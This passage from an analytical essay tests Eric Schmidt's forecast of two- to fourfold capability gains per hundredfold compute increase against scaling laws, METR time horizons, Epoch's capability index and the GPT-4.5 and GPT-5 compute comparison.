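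Schmidt didn't specify a unit of capability, and a different unit gives a very different result. If capability is the reciprocal of total loss, a turn multiplies it by 1.26 under Kaplan's law. Under the published Chinchilla equation, the first turn after GPT-4 multiplies it by 1.04, and later turns multiply it by less. All of these figures assume the scaling laws hold.

Better methods also complicate the count. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their equation to one family of models trained in one way, so it doesn't cover gains in algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters who fit nearly three turns into five years count those gains as extra compute, which assumes that a better method moves a developer further along the same curve. A better method could instead change the equation's exponents, which Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to attempt.

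### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues from these diminishing returns in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He grants that scaling has produced very impressive systems, but thinks the laws show it to be a very inefficient way to turn resources into quality.

One of his examples is a graph that OpenAI published with o1. It plots the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics exam for school students against compute on a logarithmic axis, and the result is a straight line. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires several times as much compute as the last. In computer science, a method that needs exponentially more resources for linear gains is usually close to brute force.

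Ord makes a similar calculation from Kaplan's law. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already achieved one halving. The next would take another million times as much compute, and he thought the one after that was probably out of reach. If training compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year, the next halving would take nine or ten years.

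In his view, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each result, but the next improvement still takes the same multiple of the compute used for the last one.

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse, if anything, because their curve bends away from a straight power law. He is right about total loss. In the published fit, no amount of compute could halve the total loss from GPT-4's budget, because the irreducible loss, E, is more than half of it. But that floor is enough to explain the bend, and the reducible loss still follows a power law, one much steeper than Kaplan's. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. With the Epoch exponents it takes about 50 times. Ord's factor of a million is for total loss, while these figures are for reducible loss, so his case is much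 weaker if reducible loss is what matters.

A thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that a small percentage drop in loss can reflect a large gain in skill. If someone added random tokens to every passage in the training text, every model's loss would rise by the same amount, because no model can predict them, but no model would be worse at anything useful. The same gain in skill would then appear as a smaller percentage change in total loss. Real text is also partly unpredictable, so a model's performance is better judged by how far its loss is above the lowest achievable loss than by how far it is above zero.

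Ord doesn't conclude that scaling must fail. He suggests that Amodei and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever were impressed by the laws because spending could still rise a great deal. A big company could afford an experiment costing thousands of times as much as the largest earlier one, and the possible reward included replacing more than half of human labour. Financial returns could also grow much faster than technical scores, and the returns from each model could then fund the next. Ord's argument is strong on cost, but whether the results are worth the cost depends on how loss relates to ability, which the laws don't describe.

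### Small changes in loss, large changes in ability

Gopher and Chinchilla allow a fairly direct test of that relation. The published equation gives Gopher a loss of 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94, a reduction of 3%. The measured reduction on one large collection of web pages was 3.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the average score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, so Chinchilla gave about a fifth fewer wrong answers. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tests, the average rose from 54.4% to 65.1%.

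The equation's reducible loss also falls by about a fifth from Gopher to Chinchilla. The match with MMLU may be luck, since it comes from one pair of models that also differed in training details, but it fits the idea that reducible loss is the better measure. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%.

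Fogelson and colleagues, extending earlier work by Schaeffer, propose a simple mathematical model of why a small change in loss can matter so much. If a language model must get all T tokens of an answer right, its chance of success is about e^(−LT), where L is the reducible loss per token. A slight improvement on each token therefore compounds over the length of the answer. This table applies their formula to the published Chinchilla fit.

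| Compute relative to GPT-4 | Reducible loss | Success on a 10-token answer | Success on a 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 25% | about one in a million |
| 100 | 0.069 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 71% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 | 85% | 19% |

The percentages are unrealistic. GPT-4 often writes a hundred tokens without a mistake, because many wordings count as correct and loss on web pages differs from loss on a particular task. The formula also treats each token as an independent draw. But the percentages illustrate how gains can depend on the length of the answer. The same turn of the crank doubles success on the short answer and multiplies it about a thousandfold on the long one. On tasks a model already does well, each turn roughly halves the error rate, so accuracy might go from 98% to 99%. The same scaling law can therefore produce a sudden new ability on one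 task and an improvement few users would notice on another.

Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes the related point that small reductions in loss could be "disproportionately valuable" because of the few tokens a model still gets wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had expected something similar, comparing loss to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. A flattening loss curve therefore need not mean that abilities will flatten too. But this doesn't establish that the next reduction in loss will be as useful as the last, and the equations don't predict which abilities will improve.

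### How well predictions of loss have held up

In the best-known test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of its own code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained by the same methods, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results. The prediction was very accurate. A factor of 10,000 is two turns of 100x each, so the law held over an extrapolation about as long as the one Schmidt's forecast requires.

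That is strong evidence for the method, but the company reported its own success on one dataset and withheld the model's size and training compute. Prediction is also easier for a developer that keeps everything but scale the same than for a forecaster, who must guess what data and methods developers will use five years from now.

The law that passed this test was a replacement for Kaplan's. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations would eventually contradict each other, because their law for compute would predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. In 2020 this seemed many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-4 used about 23 times that much compute. OpenAI's later equation included a floor on the loss, which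 Kaplan's law for compute lacked, so "the scaling laws have not stopped" partly means that researchers have replaced them with better ones.

Newer work suggests that the Chinchilla equation has limits too. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative that includes a feature of Kaplan's equation. Across large sets of training runs, the Chinchilla equation explains over 99% of the variation in the full data. But its errors are three to seven times larger on runs far outside the range used to fit it than on runs inside that range. The alternative's errors on these distant runs vary from nearly the same as Chinchilla's to about a sixth of them. An equation's close fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence that it will accurately predict runs 100 times larger.

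*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) goes further and argues that at very large scales, loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts. It divides loss into three components and finds, in experiments with 32 models whose sizes span five orders of magnitude, that only one, called error-entropy, shrinks as a power law. The other two hardly change. Error-entropy makes up most of the loss in small models but a decreasing share in larger ones, so total loss flattens out. Two nearly constant components would look much like Chinchilla's E, so this is a bigger problem for Kaplan's pure power law than for an equation with a floor. Total loss could also almost stop falling while error-entropy kept shrinking.

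*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions give different slopes. Developers haven't disclosed the compute figures for the largest models of 2025 and 2026, so outsiders can't check which slope applies to them.

### Predicting test scores

OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. It registered its forecasts before training finished, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

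OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate follows a power law. Fogelson's formula leads to the same shape, so the result has some theoretical support. But the method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. A new ability would be most interesting on the problems that small models always fail.

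OpenAI gave an example of a trend that reversed. GPT-4 did well on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a model's probability for the right answer rises from 25% to 35%. The model answers correctly if the three wrong options split the remaining 65% equally, but incorrectly if one of them has 40%. A forecaster must therefore predict how scale affects the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one, and loss contains no information about the wrong ones.

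Averages over many questions are easier to predict. Fogelson and colleagues report that Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves to BIG-bench and MMLU scores as a function of the logarithm of compute, and that Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that scores on many benchmarks share a common factor, which also rises with the logarithm of compute. A turn raises the score a lot on the steep part of such a curve but very little near the top, because no model can score above 100%, even if its underlying ability keeps improving.

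## What would it mean for capability to double?

Schmidt's "factor of two, factor of three, factor of four of capability" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero Celsius is just the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees. The difference in temperature is real, but the ratio depends on the scale. Length has a true zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit. Some measures of AI capability have a true zero and others don't, and nobody can check a forecast of "50 times" on a measure without one.

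### Loss and test scores

For loss, the useful ratio is between reducible losses, and it depends on which of the two fits of the Chinchilla data is right. A model with a loss of 1.90 has a reducible loss of 0.21 under the published fit and 0.08 under the later one. Halving the reducible loss would mean lowering the total to 1.795 under the published fit, but only to 1.86 under the later one. Outsiders also lack comparable loss figures for the leading models of 2024 and 2026, so they can't use loss to settle Schmidt's claim.

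Accuracy on a benchmark runs from 0% to 100%, so a model that scores 60% can never double its score. Guessing also raises the bottom of the scale, since chance alone gives 25% on four-option questions, as Epoch's Anson Ho notes.

Even in the middle of the range, "doubling" is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46% in October. The success rate doubled, while the failure rate fell from 77% to 54%, a factor of 1.4. The odds of success (successes per failure) rose by a factor of 2.9. The data give no reason to prefer one of these figures over the others. Accuracy can rise a hundredfold only if it starts at 1% or less, and where it starts depends mainly on how hard the chosen test is.

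### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI capability by how long tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

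The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of up to 30.

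METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks without such times, the researchers made their own estimates. Each AI model then attempts every task about eight times (six in METR's later work), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

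p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the length of the task.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With natural logarithms and β at 0.86, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks and 20% of the time on ten-hour tasks. This fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR calculates the confidence interval by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and measuring how much the horizon varies.

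A horizon is a length of time, so ratios between horizons are meaningful, and they can be right even when the horizons themselves are wrong. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, so a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. But if that factor were the same for tasks of every length, it would cancel when one model's horizon is divided by another's. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon for a similar reason. An unusually easy sample of tasks raises all the horizons together.

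The ratios apply only to work like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about the replacement of knowledge workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased. That criticism is too strong for comparisons between models, where much of the error cancels, but it is a serious objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of somebody's job. METR also warns against that reading in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

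### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for the main models up to February 2026. The table adds estimates for o3 from Kwa and colleagues, for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and for two later models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
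|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

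These figures come from more than one version of the test. In January, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite with 31 long tasks instead of 14. The estimates changed, though most stayed within the old confidence intervals. GPT-5's estimate rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to show where its limit was, so the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

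In March, METR (2026) examined how much the result depended on its own choices. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. Errors in the human times may also inflate the horizons of the best models. Correcting these errors might cut those horizons by 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

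METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. The time horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which repeats a report in The Information and gives no uncertainty interval. It is the least reliable number in the table, though it would fit the earlier trend.

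### How Epoch computes its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work than METR's suite. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks. No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with a model of 2026, because a test that was hard for GPT-4 is now too easy to separate the best models. But many models have taken several tests each, and these overlaps let Epoch place all the models and all the tests on one scale. The expected score of a model m on a benchmark b is

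σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all of these together from the table of scores, so adding a new model or benchmark can slightly shift the values of older ones.

This is nearly the same curve as METR's. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the scores. Epoch's scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1,000 to every C and every D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between C and D matters. Doubling every C and D and halving every α would also leave them unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says that absolute ECI values are "meaningless by themselves".

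| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by convention |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
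| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |

The last value comes from Epoch AI's staff page for Alexander Barry, the statistician who leads work on the index. The page lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved to the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The ECI can neither confirm nor refute any multiple, because lowering every score by the same amount changes the ratios between scores but not the benchmark results the index predicts. When Schmidt spoke in November 2024, the highest score in this series was o1-mini's 136.6. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166, two years later, is 1.2 times that. If Epoch had set both of its reference models 130 points lower, the ratio would be 5.4. If it had set them 136 points lower, the ratio would be 47, close to Schmidt's total.

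Differences between scores on the index are meaningful, and so are ratios of those differences, because the arbitrary zero and unit cancel. For example, Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, more than twice the rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Capability can improve twice as fast without doubling. In November 2026, METR reported on a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company was gaining about as much on the index in one year as it previously had in two.

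Epoch switched to a Bayesian version of the ECI on 4 November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. This version starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow it. It produces many possible scales, each with a score for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, and the more plausible scales appear more often. If Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra in a fifth of these scales, it has a 20% chance of being the better model.

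Separate intervals can't answer that question. Two models' intervals may overlap only because both depend on the same uncertain benchmark, and an error in that benchmark would move both scores in the same direction. The new method should therefore make it clear more often which model is ahead. But the probability that one model beats another doesn't measure how many times more capable it is, and the index still has no true zero.

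### The price of a fixed level of performance

Dollars have a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that the price of reaching a given score has halved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Sol, the company's cheaper model, beats GPT-6 Astra at about one-seventh of the cost on LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks. The two models came out less than three months apart. On another test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra for less than a third of the cost, although its basic token prices were only 20% lower. Most of that saving must have come from using fewer tokens and from a bigger discount on input that the system had already processed.

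A developer chose these tests to advertise its product, and prices also depend on profit margins. Even an independent figure would measure cost, not capability. A pocket calculator doesn't do harder sums when its price falls from $70 to $10. Cheaper performance greatly affects how widely people use AI, but Schmidt was talking about what the systems could do.

METR has tried to express ability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent produces more improvement than the human. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain in speed. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

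GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress in the contest, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively. That improvement can't be expressed as a multiple because it started from zero. METR's November update describes an ability that has not started to grow. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Since any multiple of zero is zero, a forecast of multiplication can't predict when abilities like these will appear.

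### Why a little more reliability can mean much longer tasks

Small improvements compound over the steps of a task just as they do over the tokens of an answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p and any mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length that the model finishes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success on each step | Steps finished half the time |
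|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles n. Improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, which most people would call a plateau, but it makes n ten times larger. Slow gains on short tests are therefore compatible with fast growth in the time horizon, and Schmidt and Marcus could each have found a graph that supported his view.

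Real errors are not always fatal, though. An agent that writes code can run it, see an error message and try again. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, a 99% success rate on each step has the same effect as 99.9%, and the task can be ten times as long with no improvement in the individual steps. METR's records suggest that this has been important. Kwa and colleagues looked at 31 failures by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. In 32 failures by o1, that happened only twice. (Giving up too early became more common, rising from 8 cases to 16, though o1's failures were on harder tasks.)

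METR's tasks may make recovery look easier than it is. Witkin quotes METR admitting that very few of its tasks are "punishing". A person who deletes a customer database or sends the wrong email can't try again, so the simple formula may describe some real jobs better than it describes METR's tasks.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every task, which doesn't match METR's data. Under the formula, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times as long, at almost five hours compared with 27 minutes.

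A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 made independent errors at a constant rate, nearly all the tasks should have had mixed results.

This reduces how much small gains help. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. Across all its tasks, it has a 50% chance of finishing about 33 steps. Cutting its errors tenfold on the tasks it already does well raises that to only 50 steps, because it still fails on the other half. To lengthen the horizon much further, the developer has to improve the model on the tasks it does badly.

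### Scoring Schmidt's forecast

The best starting point for the time horizon is o1. OpenAI released it in full a month after the podcast, so using it slightly understates the growth since Schmidt spoke.

| Measure | Does a ratio mean anything? | Change since late 2024 | Result for "two to four times" a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes, if everyone agrees on the floor | Not public | Can't be scored |
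| Benchmark accuracy | Only far from the ceiling | Depends on the test | Can't be scored in general |
| ECI | No | Up from 136.6 to 166 | Can't be scored |
| 50% time horizon | Yes | 18 times by February 2026, perhaps 60 by September | Well above four |
| Price of fixed performance | Yes, as a cost | A sevenfold fall in under three months on one OpenAI test | Above four, but not a measure of capability |

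The horizon grew 18-fold between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 40 minutes to 12 hours. Even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, is 7.5 times o1's horizon. To bring the growth within Schmidt's range, a sceptic would have to take that lowest value and also cut it by nearly half to correct for errors in the human times. Later models make this harder to believe, since GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week is 60 times o1's if a week is 40 hours.

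The stricter 80% standard gives similar growth. If o1's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, it was 7 to 10 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's 80% chart, 24 to 36 times as long as o1's horizon. He also argues that horizons in real laboratory work are far shorter and growing more slowly, so this multiple applies only to the kind of task METR measures.

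The ECI offers a rough cross-check. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. From o1 to GPT-6 Astra the index rose by 23 points, which implies 4.7 doublings, or a factor of 25. This is not independent evidence, because the conversion rate came from METR's own results, but it suggests that the factor of 60 may be too high and that a factor of four is much too low.

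Schmidt's figure was for a full turn, a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and there has been less than one since o1. With hardware growing fourfold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute rose about 70-fold between the releases of o1 and GPT-6 Astra. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, so the two turns to GPT-4's four minutes multiplied it by 120, or about 11 times per turn. On this measure, Schmidt's figure was too low for the earlier turns as well, and the systems may have reached his five-year total of 50 in less than two years.

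That doesn't make him right, because he never named the measure, and a forecaster who can choose the measure afterwards can hardly be proved wrong. The ECI can test one claim he made in 2024, that progress showed no sign of slowing. Epoch AI finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before. Marcus was therefore wrong if he meant that AI models in general had stopped improving quickly. He could still be right about pretraining alone, since the faster growth began around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

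The same figures give a rough exchange rate between effective compute and capability. If effective compute grew 70-fold while the horizon became 60 times as long, then each tenfold increase in effective compute came with a horizon about nine times as long and a gain of about 13 points on the ECI. Both numbers depend on an uncertain estimate of how fast methods improve, and neither shows that the compute caused the gain.

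The rate may also not last. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2025) asks how much further scaling and better algorithms would improve AI systems once they match top humans. METR's unit becomes hard to use at that point, because METR measures a task's length by timing people who complete it, which is impossible for tasks that no person can finish.

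## How much of recent progress came from compute?

Capability rose quickly between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the models of 2026, but this supports the "turns of the crank" argument only if additional compute caused the rise. The best test is to compare OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 used far more training compute than GPT-4 and disappointed many people, while GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 and did better.

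### GPT-4.5

Outside estimates put GPT-4.5's training compute at ten to fifteen times GPT-4's, with nearly all of it used for pretraining. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, three months after press reports that it was falling short while still called Orion. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, recalls widespread disappointment that seemed to confirm headlines saying scaling was dead. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. He called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

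A turn of the crank is a hundredfold increase in compute, so a tenfold increase is only half a turn. The scaling laws predict a modest gain from it. In the published Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute leaves 70% of the reducible loss, compared with 49% after a full turn. Schmidt's two- to fourfold gain per turn becomes a gain of 1.4 to 2 times for half a turn. The argument therefore doesn't imply that a tenfold increase would produce another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

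Forecasters disagree about whether GPT-4.5 delivered even that much. Some argue that it did, since it scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. Vladimir Nesov thought people were comparing it with the wrong models. He argued that it was very impressive next to the original GPT-4, but that by 2025 its rivals had perhaps a third of its compute and newer training methods. In his view, the comparison with those rivals showed only that tripling compute does not make a great impression.

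Critics answered that GPT-4.5, unlike GPT-4, had not amazed people or forced researchers to write harder benchmarks. OpenAI hardly promoted the model and soon shelved it. The critics also asked why, if it was such a strong base, OpenAI hadn't trained it to reason, as it had done with smaller models. Nesov attributed this to hardware. He estimated that a model on this scale could have around 7 trillion parameters, which fill about 7 terabytes of memory. The best servers generally available until 2025 held 1.5 terabytes, so long chains of reasoning would have been slow and expensive. The critics regarded slowness and expense as flaws of scaling in their own right.

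The critics could be right even if loss fell exactly as the scaling laws predicted, because the gains could have become less useful. For example, if developers had already trained GPT-4 on most of the world's books, a bigger training run might mainly make a model better at predicting internet chatter.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of compute. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in methods since the original GPT-4, so scale doesn't explain all of its higher SWE-bench score. Its 2025 rivals had reasoning training, so their success doesn't prove that the extra pretraining was useless. The episode is weak evidence that pretraining had stopped working, but much stronger evidence that OpenAI had found cheaper ways to improve a model.

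### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain. That would make it the first model in the series to use less than its predecessor. It still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

Most developers used to spend a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning techniques made compute spent on later training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that tripling this compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and that the techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, with these techniques a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining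 and $2 million on later training to match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or trained the smaller model for much longer. Either would have taken more time, more experiments, and a larger set of suitable training problems, while Anthropic was ahead in coding and customers were waiting. Chips were also scarce. Transformer reports You's estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000 of them. By another estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users.

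These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though it took less to train.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A threefold increase is about a quarter of a turn, which would yield only a 1.4-fold gain even at Schmidt's highest rate. Yet o3 had a time horizon about 28 times GPT-4's and scored 21 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, but they often didn't produce the best models. Grok 4 used 25 times GPT-4's compute, yet Transformer notes that testers did not find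 it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

So if the crank means pretraining, it hardly turned for the best models between 2023 and mid-2025, but they still became more capable. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, instead saw a pause, writing that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". He meant that developers would return to it once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

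### Two more things to scale

Reinforcement learning and inference also use compute, so the move away from pretraining gave developers two more cranks to turn. They can use more compute in reinforcement learning by giving the model more problems or repeating the same ones, and more in inference by letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers.

The straight-line graph that OpenAI published with o1 was one of two. One shows accuracy in a school mathematics competition rising with reinforcement learning compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute.

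The two are connected, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. In one early example that Toby Ord examined, the trained model wrote about 30 times as much before answering, and most of the improvement came from that extra length. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for the longer reasoning on every question.

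In October 2025, Ord used OpenAI's graphs to compare the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later graph for o3 was consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

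Ord used earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, he estimated that it would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

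| What the developer scales | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% in the competition | Increase worth one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Not estimated | 100 times |
| Inference | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

He thought a further millionfold increase out of reach, since after Grok 4 it would take about five years of the world's electricity production.

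The calculation is clever but fragile, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of the o1 graphs, the scores come from one mathematics competition, and the last step joins estimates from different systems. The conversion also turns a small error in a slope into a huge one. If reinforcement learning were two thirds as effective as inference per order of magnitude, instead of half, the millionfold figure would drop to about 30,000-fold.

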